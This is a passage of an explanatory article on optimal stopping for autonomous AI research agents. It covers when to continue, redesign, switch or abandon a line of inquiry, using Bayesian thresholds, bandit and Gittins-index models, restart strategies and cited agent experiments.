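# When an autonomous research agent should abandon a failing line of inquiry

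## What is decided when a research agent abandons a line of inquiry?

A research agent is an AI system that does research largely on its own. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and chooses what to try next. Most published examples work on machine learning, where experiments are software and need no laboratory. A run is one continuous attempt at a task and can last hours, days or occasionally weeks. Much of what an agent tries during a run fails. When an idea gives poor results, the agent must continue with it, test it differently or abandon it.

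A line of inquiry is one idea together with the experiments meant to test or develop it. Deciding when to drop one is what mathematicians call a stopping problem, in which someone must choose when to end a search that uses resources as it continues. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* that this decision can't be settled in advance, because an idea's worth shows only once someone has run it. They cite an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, in which experts carried out research ideas from language models and from people. After execution, the scores of the language models' ideas fell much further than those of the people's ideas, and on many measures the ranking of the two groups flipped.

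### The agent, its harness and its budget

A language model alone only turns text into more text. The software around it, the harness (some papers say scaffold), makes it an agent. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word to the tack that ties a draught horse to a cart, and gives four necessary parts:

- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation
- tools through which the model can read files, run commands or search
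- management of the context, meaning the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once
- controls, such as spending limits and checks, that work whether or not the model obeys instructions

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats setting the rule for when execution may stop as one of the harness's functions. So "the agent quit" can mean that the model concluded the idea was exhausted or that a rule in the harness ended the run. Some systems combine the model's judgment with a harness rule. In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model chooses whether to stop, but the harness prevents it from stopping if either of the last two rounds improved on the best result.

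The harness also affects the decision through memory, since a model can weigh only the failures it can still read. Wang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without a record of past rounds available when the model made its decision. On a forecasting task, the loop reduced the average error from 0.4382 to 0.4172 with the full record, but only to 0.4299 without it. Without the record, it also repeated some directions. The comparison covers only two tasks, though the loop also did better with the record on the second, an image classification task.

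Continuing a line of inquiry uses tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill model use), GPU time (time on the processors that train and run models) and wall-clock time (elapsed time). *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave each run 12 hours, a single GPU and $10 of model use, which bought about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) allowed six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for GPUs. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) worked for about ten weeks, used about 2,400 GPU-hours and tested roughly a hundred hypotheses.

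These budgets run down at different rates. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ended its turn whenever it had submitted a training job, so a job that ran for six days used GPU time and calendar time but hardly any tokens. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. How much an agent loses by spending another day on a weak idea therefore depends on which resource is short.

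### What an agent can drop

An agent can abandon work at four levels, from smallest to largest: a single query (such as a literature search that turns up nothing), an experiment, an approach (the line of inquiry proper), or the whole project. Dropping a query loses seconds of work, but an agent that drops an approach discards everything it has built on it, usually when no single result has shown that the approach fails.

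Who decides can differ from level to level. Safdar and Saadeldin asked their agent to design an unusual kind of image classifier. After each experiment, a fixed rule required the agent to keep the change if it beat the best design so far and revert it otherwise. The agent chose which hypothesis to take up next. But the human team decided when to end the project, closing it after eighteen hypotheses in the last phase because gains had levelled off and the team wanted to finish its analysis.

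A rule for dropping individual experiments can also end a whole approach. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that keeping only immediate improvements amounts to greedy hill-climbing. An approach that makes results worse before it makes them better will then be abandoned after its first experiment, even though nobody has judged the approach as a whole. Agents that readily drop small things will not necessarily drop large ones either. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents rerun and revise experiments freely without ever starting the project over.

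### The four options

When an agent reviews a line of inquiry, it has four options.

| Option | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on with the same idea and the same way of testing it |
| Redesign | Keeps the question but changes the method, data or measure used to answer it |
| Switch | Drops the idea and takes up another |
| Stop and report | Ends the work and records what it found, including a failure |

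Existing systems give the agent slightly different options. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), Liu, Qiu and colleagues let the agent proceed when the evidence supports the hypothesis, refine when results are weak but the direction is sound, and pivot when the approach is fundamentally flawed. The choice between redesigning the current approach and switching to another therefore depends on where the agent thinks the fault lies. *AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, lets the agent continue, revise, scale up or stop. When the agent stops, it records the hypothesis as supported, falsified or inconclusive, so a well-evidenced negative result counts as a proper outcome of research.

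An agent can choose only from the options it has. None of Liu and colleagues' three verdicts allows it to end with nothing. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and did not allow the agent to abstain, which they concede may have led one agent to write up a negative result when its attempts failed.

One of Wang and colleagues' runs, on the forecasting task, shows how the choices follow one another. The agent had ten rounds and could test three candidates in each. In the first three rounds it tried designs from three published families, and none beat the starting error, so an agent that stopped there would have reported a failure. In round four it reviewed those results and switched to a new goal, modelling the relations between the data's channels, which reduced the error from 0.4382 to 0.4226. It continued on that line for three rounds and reached 0.4172. A further refinement did not improve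 the result, and the agent stopped in round nine, before using its full budget.

### Finishing, crashing and declining

An agent that ends a run has finished, rather than abandoned it, if it has reached its goal or has a result worth delivering. The agent that stopped in round nine had finished in this sense. It said it stopped because its gains had shrunk to zero and its result already surpassed the strongest published one it knew of. Without a fixed target, though, finishing is harder to distinguish from abandoning. This agent delivered its best model and, in the same step, gave up on improving it.

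An agent makes no decision when it crashes or runs out of money. In the experiments of Kirgis and colleagues, a software fault broke one agent's session fourteen times, and each time the harness reset the agent and pointed it back to its files. Garikaparthi and colleagues' agent worked until it either submitted a final result or exhausted its budget, and an observer can learn about the agent's judgement only when it submits.

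An agent that declines a task does so before there is any evidence about the idea, perhaps because it judges the task impossible or not worth the resources. Quitting just after starting is similar. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis and a plan for falsifying it but no experiment. Counting this run as an abandoned line of inquiry would be misleading, because the agent never tested the hypothesis.

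### False kills and false continues

An agent deciding whether to abandon a line of inquiry or a run can make two errors. A false kill stops work that would have succeeded, and a false continue continues work that will fail. The budget wasted by a false continue shows up in the spending, but nobody sees the result lost to a false kill.

An agent that abandons fewer good runs tends to continue more bad ones, and vice versa, because the two look much alike early on. Both produce error messages and disappointing numbers. Some good runs will show any sign of trouble the agent uses, so a rule that acts on fainter signs stops more bad runs but also more good ones.

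*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this for programming tasks. It compares a small monitor, a separate model trained to watch a run and estimate whether it will fail, with general-purpose models. In one set of 425 runs, 306 succeeded when left alone and 119 failed. The small monitor would have stopped 6 of the failing runs and 3 of the successful ones, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Terra would have stopped 29 failing runs and 32 successful ones. Both were about equally good at ranking failing runs as more likely to fail than successful ones, with an AUROC of about 0.62 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how readily each one stopped a run. A monitor that stops runs less readily interrupts fewer successful runs but misses more failing ones, and reducing both errors requires a better signal of which runs will fail.

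A false kill can be a good decision. The agent was right to stop if success would have taken more resources than it was worth. It is also right to give up a one-in-a-hundred chance, even if that line would have succeeded. The two errors are defined by their outcomes, but the quality of a decision depends on the odds and the resources required at the time.

### Why research is harder than a task with an automatic check

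Liang and colleagues could count false kills because their programming tasks had automatic pass-or-fail tests and because they let every run finish before replaying it to see where a monitor would have stopped it. Research often has neither an automatic test nor a finished run to replay.

On some tasks, an agent has no score to rely on and must judge for itself whether a line of inquiry is making progress. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call tasks open-ended if they lack a well-defined, objective measure of progress or scientific value. They give the example of studying a circuit inside a language model. A list of all the circuit's weights and computations is accurate, but researchers would generally value it far less than an insightful explanation of how the circuit works.

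Even where a score exists, success may be rare. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five recent machine-learning papers, removed the central method from each paper's code and asked an agent to beat the remaining baselines. It did so in 1 of 15 runs. The agent used GPT-5, a model from 2025, so the rate is dated, but it shows why accuracy is a poor test of a stopping rule when success is rare. A rule that predicted failure every time would have been right in 14 of the 15 runs, but it would have stopped the only successful run, which also beat the published method. Gains can also be concentrated within a project. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, a single early hypothesis accounted for about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

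The feedback is also noisy, since the same program gives different scores with different random seeds. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a harness that accepts an improvement immediately only if it exceeds twice the usual variation between such repeats, and reruns anything smaller. Noise becomes a bigger problem as a run goes on. In the optimisation logs that *Rehearse* (2026) analyses, 70% of an agent's changes improved the result in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards, while the average size of a successful improvement fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. By the time the agent has to judge whether a line is exhausted, the remaining gains may be too small to distinguish from luck. Even a clear negative result needs interpreting, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that the method may be flawed, the evaluation may be wrong, or the result may itself be an interesting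 finding.

Finally, nobody learns what a dropped line would have yielded. An agent's log records the mistake if it carries on and fails, but if it drops a good idea the log ends there, so an agent that habitually quits too soon gathers no evidence against its habit. Researchers can partly get round this by using questions whose answers they already know. Du and Chung gave agents the research questions of three published papers and withheld the findings. The agents therefore had something to find, though any particular line they abandoned might not have led to it.

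### A running example

Suppose an agent is looking for a training method that cuts a model's error by a tenth. It has one idea, which has an even chance of being workable. If the idea is workable, each day of work has about a one in ten chance of success, however many days have already failed, so success takes ten days on average. If it isn't, no amount of work will help. Success is worth 100 units, and each day of work subtracts 2. The agent sees only whether it has succeeded, and the example leaves out partial results, noise and rival ideas.

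If the agent knew the idea could work, it would continue until it succeeded, spending 20 units on average for a prize of 100. It would not start if it knew the idea could not work. Since it knows neither, suppose it sets a deadline and quits if it has not succeeded by then.

| Deadline | Chance of killing an idea that can work | Spent on an idea that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 61% | 10 units |
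| 10 days | 37% | 20 units |
| 20 days | 14% | 40 units |
| 30 days | 5% | 60 units |

The middle column shows the risk of a false kill, and the right-hand column shows the loss from a false continue. Moving the deadline from day 10 to day 20 saves nearly a quarter of the workable ideas but doubles what the agent loses on a hopeless one. Whether the later deadline is better depends on how likely the idea is to work after ten days without success.

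## When should a single line of inquiry be dropped?

The agent in the running example should quit after about 14 days without success. We get this limit by calculating how much each failed day lowers the chance that the idea can work, then finding when the likely benefit of another day no longer justifies the resources it would use.

### How failure lowers the odds

Let p be the probability that the idea can work, r the rate at which a workable idea succeeds (0.1 per day in the example), V the value of success (100) and c the cost of a day's work (2). A workable idea has still not succeeded after t days with probability exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. An unworkable idea has certainly not succeeded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two cases:

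p after t days = p·exp(−rt) / (p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p)

The result is easier to use as odds, the probability that the idea can work divided by the probability that it can't. After t days without success, the odds are the starting odds times exp(−rt). In the example, the odds start even, at 1, and fall to 0.37 after ten days without success, which is a probability of 27%.

Repeated failure is evidence against an idea only if the agent would notice a success. If a bug hides every good result, the agent learns nothing about the idea from ten days of failure.

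### The threshold

The chance of success on the next day is about p·r, so another day of work yields p·r·V on average. Continuing is worthwhile only while p·r·V exceeds c, which means while p is above the stopping threshold of c/(rV). In the example, the threshold is 2/(0.1 × 100), or 0.2.

| Days without success | Probability that the idea can work | Expected return from one more day |
|---|---|---|
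| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 14 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.5 |

The return falls to the daily cost of 2 on day 14. Setting the shrinking odds equal to the odds at the threshold gives the date directly, with ln the natural logarithm:

quitting time = (1/r) · ln[ starting odds × (rV − c)/c ]

For the example this is 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 days.

An agent that misses the best deadline by a few days loses little. With a deadline of T days, it earns, on average, p(V − c/r)(1 − exp(−rT)) − (1 − p)cT. The first term is the expected gain from a workable idea, and the second is the expected loss from an unworkable one. The best deadline, day 14, earns 16.1 units, compared with 15.3 for day 10 and 14.6 for day 20. Even with the best deadline, the agent abandons a quarter of the workable ideas, because saving them would cost more than they are worth.

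Changing one input at a time moves the date further:

| Change to the example | Threshold | Quit after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 14 days |
| Starting probability of 0.9 | 0.2 | 36 days |
| Success rate halved | 0.4 | 8 days |
| Success rate doubled | 0.1 | 11 days |
| Value of success doubled | 0.1 | 22 days |
| Daily cost doubled | 0.4 | 4 days |

The agent should drop the slower line in the third row sooner, even though a failed day is weaker evidence against it, because each day also returns half as much and in the example that effect is larger. It should also drop a faster line sooner, because when success ought to come quickly, a week without it is strong evidence that the idea can't work.

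### Past spending and other uses of the compute

The threshold doesn't include the 28 units the agent has spent by day 14. Those units are gone whether it stops or continues, so they can't favour either choice. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, likewise adds the cost of past observations to both the cost of stopping and the cost of continuing, so it cancels. The earlier work can affect the decision only as evidence, through p, or by leaving equipment or code that reduces the time or resources the remaining work needs.

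The formula does include the value of what the agent could do instead. If the same processors could produce 2 units a day on other work, another day on this idea uses up or forgoes 4 units in total rather than 2. The threshold doubles to 0.4, and the agent should quit after 4 days instead of 14. If the processors would otherwise be idle, the total stays at 2 units.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the price of the alternative also affects when an agent should give up a search. The agent lacks one requirement for its task and can either search for it or pay a fee to ask a person. In the paper's example, it should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Even a very high fee justifies only a few more searches, presumably because each failure makes the next search less promising.

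### The economic models behind the rule

Economists have studied this decision as a bandit problem, a choice between options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives each player a safe option with a known income and a risky one, which pays lump sums at random times if it is good and never pays if it is bad. Until a payment arrives, the player's belief that the risky option is good falls according to the formula above. The first payment proves that it is good.

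Unlike in the running example, a good option in this model keeps paying after the first success, so a success is worth more than the payment it brings. Suppose the safe option yields 1 unit a day and a good risky one yields 2 a day on average, in payments that come about every ten days. A player who considers only immediate income would give up when the chance that the risky option is good falls below 50%. If the player discounts future income by 1% a day, the best cut-off is about 8%, according to the formula that Keller and colleagues derive. The equivalent in research is a method that would be useful in every later project. An agent that counted only the method's value to the present project would abandon it much too early.

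The cut-off falls further if several players share their results and act for their joint benefit. With five players it is about 2%, since all five gain from one discovery. But when each player considers only its own income, Keller and colleagues find an equilibrium in which all of them give up at the single player's cut-off, because each would rather leave the trials to the others.

Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, studied a project with a single prize, essentially the same as the running example. In the symbols used here, their efficient threshold is also c/(rV). They then considered an entrepreneur who does the research with an investor's money. She can spend the money on herself, and the investor can't enforce a contract against it. The expected return must then cover the daily cost twice, once to repay the investor and once to make honest work as attractive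 to the entrepreneur as taking the money. Bergemann and Hege show that funding therefore ends at twice the efficient threshold. In the running example, that is a probability of 0.4, which the project reaches after only four days of work. So a funder who quits early may do so because they don't trust the researcher, even if both agree about the idea.

### Evidence that arrives gradually

In the running example, the only possible favorable result is complete success. Most experiments give weaker evidence, both for and against a hypothesis. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a stopping rule for that case, now called the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the experimenter multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Testing continues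 until the odds cross one of two limits, and the limit they cross determines which hypothesis the experimenter accepts.

Suppose an idea that works beats the baseline in 70% of repeated trials, while a useless one does so in 50%. Each win then multiplies the odds that the idea works by 1.4, and each loss multiplies them by 0.6. Suppose also that the agent starts at even odds, abandons the idea if the probability that it works falls below 0.2, and accepts it if that probability rises above 0.95. The agent would abandon the idea after three straight losses but would need nine straight wins to accept it. A mixture of wins and losses can keep the test going much longer, with no fixed deadline, because each win offsets part of a loss.

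The best limits depend on the resources each trial uses and the harm from each kind of error, and finding them usually takes numerical approximation. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof applies to two precisely defined hypotheses, and an agent that can't say how often a working idea should win can't calculate the likelihood ratio the test uses.

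### When looking one day ahead is enough

The threshold c/(rV) comes from comparing the cost of one more day with the return from that day alone. Mathematicians call this a one-stage look-ahead rule. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter from the same textbook, gives the main condition under which this rule is the best possible: once the criterion for stopping is met, it must stay met whatever happens next. The running example meets this condition because p can only fall until the idea succeeds, and success ends the work, so once a day isn't worth its cost, no later day will be.

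If the condition fails, the rule can make the agent stop too soon. But when looking one step ahead favours continuing, continuing is still right, provided the inputs are correct.

An agent that looks only one day ahead can reject worthwhile work when progress comes in stages. Suppose the agent can start work on an idea only after a three-day pilot, which costs 6 units and succeeds half the time. No day of the pilot can earn anything, so the agent never begins. But a successful pilot leads to the original problem, which is worth 16.1 units, and half of that is more than 6, so the pilot is worth running even though the chance of eventual success is less than one in five. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, based their analysis on the fact that whoever funds one stage of research can review the project before funding the next.

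A success rate that rises with time causes a similar problem. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of an angler who pays for each hour at a lake. The angler can safely compare the next moment's expected catch with its cost if the chance of catching any given fish falls over time. This simple comparison fails if the chance rises, because the angler may have to sit through a poor first hour to reach a good third one. An agent that spends its first days building tools for an experiment is in the second situation, as was Safdar and Saadeldin's agent under its keep-or-revert rule.

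Noisy evidence can also make one more trial look worthless when ten would be valuable, because a single repeat may be too weak to change the agent's mind whatever its result. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, trace several apparent paradoxes to this pattern, in which early measurements may add less than later ones. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) addresses the problem for a language-model agent that can keep working or escalate the task. Its method works backwards from the last step, comparing the cost of escalating with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of deciding well from then on. More evidence is valuable because it may change what the agent does. It doesn't make the agent more hopeful on average, since the agent's present belief already allows for the good and bad news that may come.

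Work on a doomed idea may teach the agent something useful for other projects. If each day's work produces knowledge worth 1 unit to them, the net loss per day falls from 2 units to 1, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the agent should continue for 22 days. Looking one step ahead also fails when several ideas compete for the same budget, as Scully and Terenin (2025) show in *The Gittins Index*.

### When the inputs are guesses

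All of these results require values for p, r and V, which nobody knows in real research. An untried idea has no record of success, the value of a finding may take years to become clear, and few ideas are simply workable or unworkable. An agent that multiplies three guesses may get a precise threshold that no evidence supports.

Past projects can supply rough figures for this decision. *Learning When to Quit* uses records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that develops internet standards, where teams repeatedly chose whether to revise, publish or abandon a proposal. The study uses those choices to estimate how quickly teams learn whether their idea is good. It also estimates that 60% of proposals were publishable, but only a third of the good ones survived the review process. Such figures describe a population of projects, though, and a new idea may not belong to any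 population that anyone has recorded.

The probability of success, p, may matter little if a researcher can always drop a project and look for another. Ilia Tsetlin, Kevin McCardle and Robert Winkler modelled this situation and summarised their results in INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*. They found that when p is below about 50%, the best stopping time hardly depends on it. The best time depends mainly on how fast new projects turn up and how fast good ones succeed. If every project is unlikely to succeed, the low odds reduce the value of both the current project and its replacement. In the running example, p matters a great deal because nothing replaces the idea.

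Suppose the true starting probability p is 0.5 but the agent believes it is 0.9. The agent updates correctly after every failure, but it starts from odds of 9 instead of 1, so it needs an extra 10 × ln 9, or 22 days, of failure to become as pessimistic as it should be. It quits on day 36 and earns 3.1 units on average instead of 16.1. The table gives the results for other beliefs, with the true probability still at 0.5.

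| Believed starting probability | Quits after | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | never starts | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 days | 11.3 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 14 days | 16.1 |
| 0.7 | 22 days | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 36 days | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 43 days | −3.8 |

The rule still works well when the agent's estimates are moderately wrong. An agent that believes 0.7 loses less than one that believes 0.3, so slight optimism does less harm here than equal pessimism. An agent that misjudges r by a factor of two in either direction loses at most 2 units. Extreme optimism is much worse because the loss has no limit. An agent certain that the idea can work will never quit, since no number of failures can lower a probability of 1.

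Large errors of this kind do occur. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If p in the running example is 22% but the agent believes it is 77%, the agent should quit after about a day, having gained almost nothing. Instead it works for 26 days and loses 24 units on average. This is only an illustration, because the 22% is a success rate for whole tasks, not the chance that an idea is workable.

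Agents' estimates can still be useful. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping runs that the model judged infeasible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failures but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training a weak agent's confidence against the outcomes of its runs made that confidence a reliable early signal. A deadline that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion is a simpler protection. With a 20-day limit, the agent that believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 earns 14.6 units instead of 3.1.

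## How do rival ideas and fresh starts change the decision?

An agent with several ideas should sometimes test a less promising one first, and it may need to pause an idea and return to it later. It can also abandon a run but keep the idea by restarting the task from scratch. None of this arises in the running example, where the agent has one idea and gains nothing by restarting.

### Which idea to try first

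The standard model for choosing among rival ideas is Pandora's problem, which Weitzman named in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She knows the fee for opening each box and the chance of each prize it might hold. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and stops when she likes, but keeps only the best prize she has found. Weitzman's example was a company developing rival technologies for the same purpose when it would use only one.

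Suppose an agent has two lines of inquiry, and each takes 5 units to test.

| Line | Chance of success | Prize | Expected net return | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 15 | 75 |
| B | 60% | 50 | 25 | 41.7 |

B has the higher expected return, but the agent should test A first. Weitzman's rule ranks lines by their reservation value s, which solves

E[max(X − s, 0)] = cost

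where X is the prize and E means the average. The left side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds s, with any shortfall counted as zero. An agent that already held a result worth s would therefore gain nothing, on average, by paying for the test. For A, 0.2 × (100 − s) = 5 gives s = 75. For B, 0.6 × (50 − s) = 5 gives about 41.7. The agent should always test the line with the highest reservation value next, and stop once its best result exceeds the reservation value of every untested line.

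Both orders lead to the same prize, worth 44 units on average, but starting with A takes fewer tests on average. If the agent starts with B, it always runs both tests, because A is worth testing even when the agent already holds B's 50. It spends 10 units and nets 34. If it starts with A, the test succeeds one time in five, and the agent can then skip B. This order uses 9 units on average and nets 35.

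When a line either succeeds or yields nothing, its reservation value is the prize minus the ratio of its cost to its chance of success. If the prizes are equal, the agent should start with the line with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. More generally, only the upper end of a line's possible results affects its place in the order, since the agent can ignore a poor result and move on. Weitzman concluded that unlikely ideas with large payoffs are good candidates to investigate early.

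The gain from the right order can be small. In Weitzman's example, one technology is worth 55.5 on its own and the other 19.7. Starting with the weaker one is better, but only slightly, with a value of 56.3 instead of 55.9. An agent that looked just one test ahead would pick B in the table and lose only 1 unit. But Scully and Terenin point out that in other cases this shortcut can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

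The rule also assumes that the agent can afford to test every line if necessary. If it has money for only one test, it should choose B. Weitzman notes that a deadline similarly moves the best policy towards less risky options. An agent near the end of its budget should therefore be more cautious than it was at the start.

### Lines that the agent can pause

In Weitzman's model, opening a box reveals everything about it. Research usually reveals a line's worth gradually, and the agent can stop partway. The Gittins index extends the reservation value to this case. It compares the line with a single alternative, a guaranteed reward that the agent can take now or later. The index is the size of reward at which the agent would be equally happy to take it now or to do at least one more step of work first. For an unopened box, the index equals the reservation value.

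After each step the agent updates the index of the line it has just worked on, then works on whichever line has the highest index. Scully and Terenin prove that under the model's assumptions a policy is optimal if and only if it follows this rule.

In the running example, another day of work brings success with probability p·r. If the agent already holds a guaranteed payment, success adds only the difference between V and that payment. Setting this expected gain equal to the daily cost gives

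index = V − c/(rp)

which is 100 − 20/p with the example's numbers.

| Days without success | Probability that the idea can work | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60 |
| 5 | 38% | 47 |
| 10 | 27% | 26 |
| 14 | 20% | about 0 |

The index reaches zero on the day the agent should quit under the single-line threshold. Suppose the agent has a second idea for winning the same prize, identical except that it starts with a 38% chance of being workable, which gives it an index of 47. The agent should work on the first idea for five days and then alternate between the two, so that their indices fall together.

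The rival idea affects when the agent pauses the first one, but if neither succeeds, the agent still spends 14 days in total on the first idea. A result the agent already has shortens that total. If it has a method worth 30, for example, it should drop the first idea for good once the index falls to 30, after about nine days.

These figures assume that the second idea can wait without losing value. In the model that INSEAD Knowledge summarises, better opportunities may pass while a researcher works on a project, so a researcher who finds new projects faster should give up on an unresolved one sooner. Language models can propose new ideas in minutes, which is probably a reason for research agents to run shorter trials, provided the new ideas are as good as the old ones.

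### Where research breaks the assumptions

The proof assumes that the agent knows the probabilities for every line, that the lines are independent, and that a paused line stays as the agent left it. It also assumes that switching between lines takes no time or effort, but a research agent that returns to an old line may have to reload files and work out what it was doing.

Independence between ideas is the hardest condition to meet. An agent's ideas often share a dataset, a code base or a scientific assumption, so the failure of one makes the others less likely to succeed. A test can then be worth running for what it reveals about the other ideas, even if the idea being tested would bring little gain. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should explore such informative options earlier, but he saw no simple rule for doing so.

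*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of rules for learning about the alternatives during the search. Search in Weitzman's model always ends, but *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) finds that the best search may continue forever if projects differ enough and it is possible that none can succeed.

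New ideas can also appear during a project. According to Scully and Terenin, the index rule remains optimal if work on one line randomly generates others, but it can be suboptimal if new lines arrive in an arbitrary pattern or if the agent may adopt a method without testing it. They argue that the index is often a strong guide even then, because it still compares each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

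### Using the index to direct a language model

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities at the start can sometimes learn them as it searches. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer a language model generates as a box, and a second model scores the answers. The usual method, best-of-N, generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Their method estimates the reservation value from the scores so far, adds a margin for uncertainty, and stops when the best score exceeds the total.

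On two collections of prompts, this method matched the scores of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers. But the task was easier than research because all the boxes came from the same distribution and the agent received a score immediately after opening each one.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply the index to an agent that reasons at length. They picture everything the agent might write as a tree. Each point in the tree is a partial reasoning trace (the text so far), and each branch adds tokens at a fixed cost per token. A forecasting model predicts the scores the agent might get at the end of each branch. The agent uses these forecasts to calculate an index for every branch it has not yet tried.

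The highest index then tells the agent what to do:

- extend the current trace, if the highest index belongs to a continuation of it
- branch, if the highest index belongs to a continuation from an earlier point
- restart, if the highest index belongs to a new trace from the beginning
- stop, if the best score so far is at least as high as every index

Suppose the agent's best score is 50 and we subtract 1 point for every 1,000 tokens it uses. This example ignores any further options each choice might open.

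| Option | Tokens | Forecast | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the current trace | 2,000 | 20% chance of scoring 70 | 60 |
| Branch from an earlier step | 4,000 | 40% chance of scoring 75 | 65 |
| Restart | 10,000 | 25% chance of scoring 95 | 55 |

The agent should branch first. If the branch scores 75, the agent should stop, because no other index is as high. If the branch fails, the agent should extend the current trace, and restart only if that fails too. An agent that already had a score of 70 would stop without trying any of the three options.

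A short extension may be valuable mainly because it makes a longer one possible. Achille and Soatto give the example of an answer that takes 1,024 tokens, which the agent can't reach without first writing 512. The index of the shorter extension must then include the value of what follows, just as the value of a pilot study includes that of the main experiment.

Achille and Soatto's rule is a theoretical result and depends on forecasts the agent would have to learn. They acknowledge that nobody knows in advance whether 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of reasoning will produce a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses the index for a narrower decision, when to stop sampling possible next steps and commit to the best one. It estimates the distribution of scores from the samples so far and sets a low cost early in the search to encourage exploration.

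### When to start the same task again

Achille and Soatto treat a restart as one more branch of the tree. Computer scientists had already studied restarts separately, for programs whose running time varies because they make random choices. A language-model agent is similar, since two runs with the same instructions can take different paths.

Suppose a run finishes in 1 hour with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 100 hours. An agent that never restarts takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 hours on average. An agent that restarts after every unsuccessful hour has a one in ten chance of finishing on each attempt, so it takes 10 hours on average.

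For any time limit t, the average total time with restarts is

average length of the runs that finish within t + (chance of missing the limit / chance of meeting it) × t

With a limit of one hour, this is 1 + 9 × 1, or 10. If the agent knows the distribution of run times, the best policy uses the same limit every time, because each run is independent of the last and the agent faces the same problem after every restart (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025, *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*).

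The calculation leaves out setup time, but a research agent may have to reinstall software or reload data each time it restarts. In this example, restarting every hour is still better as long as each setup takes less than about nine hours.

Restarting is useful if, at some point in a run, the expected time remaining is longer than the expected time for a new run. In the example, a run that hasn't finished after an hour has 99 hours left, while a new run takes 90.1 on average. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives a quicker check. He shows that restarts help whenever the median run time is less than half the mean, which is a sign that a few very long runs account for much of the time. The check can miss cases where restarting helps, including the example, where the median is 100 hours.

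Training runs can follow this pattern. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) studied simple neural networks trained on thyroid disease data. Some runs took far longer than most, and restarting at a fixed limit reduced the expected training time by 40%.

Restarts are useless when a run gets closer to finishing as it goes on. If every run takes exactly eight hours, stopping one after seven wastes seven hours. Lorenz reports that restarts also fail to help when run times are spread evenly over a range, and make no difference when a run's chance of finishing in the next hour stays the same however long it has lasted. A workable idea in the running example has this constant chance, so restarting it gains nothing.

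A restart can help only if the new run might avoid the problem that held up the old one. An agent that made a poor early choice of software may choose differently next time. But if the idea itself is wrong, every new run will have the same problem.

### When the run times are unknown

An agent seldom knows the distribution of run times, so it can't calculate the best limit. Doubling the limit after every failure can go badly wrong. In the example, a run of any length up to 64 hours has the same one in ten chance of succeeding as a one-hour run, so the agent spends more and more time for the same chance.

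Luby and colleagues proposed a safer sequence in 1993. The limits are

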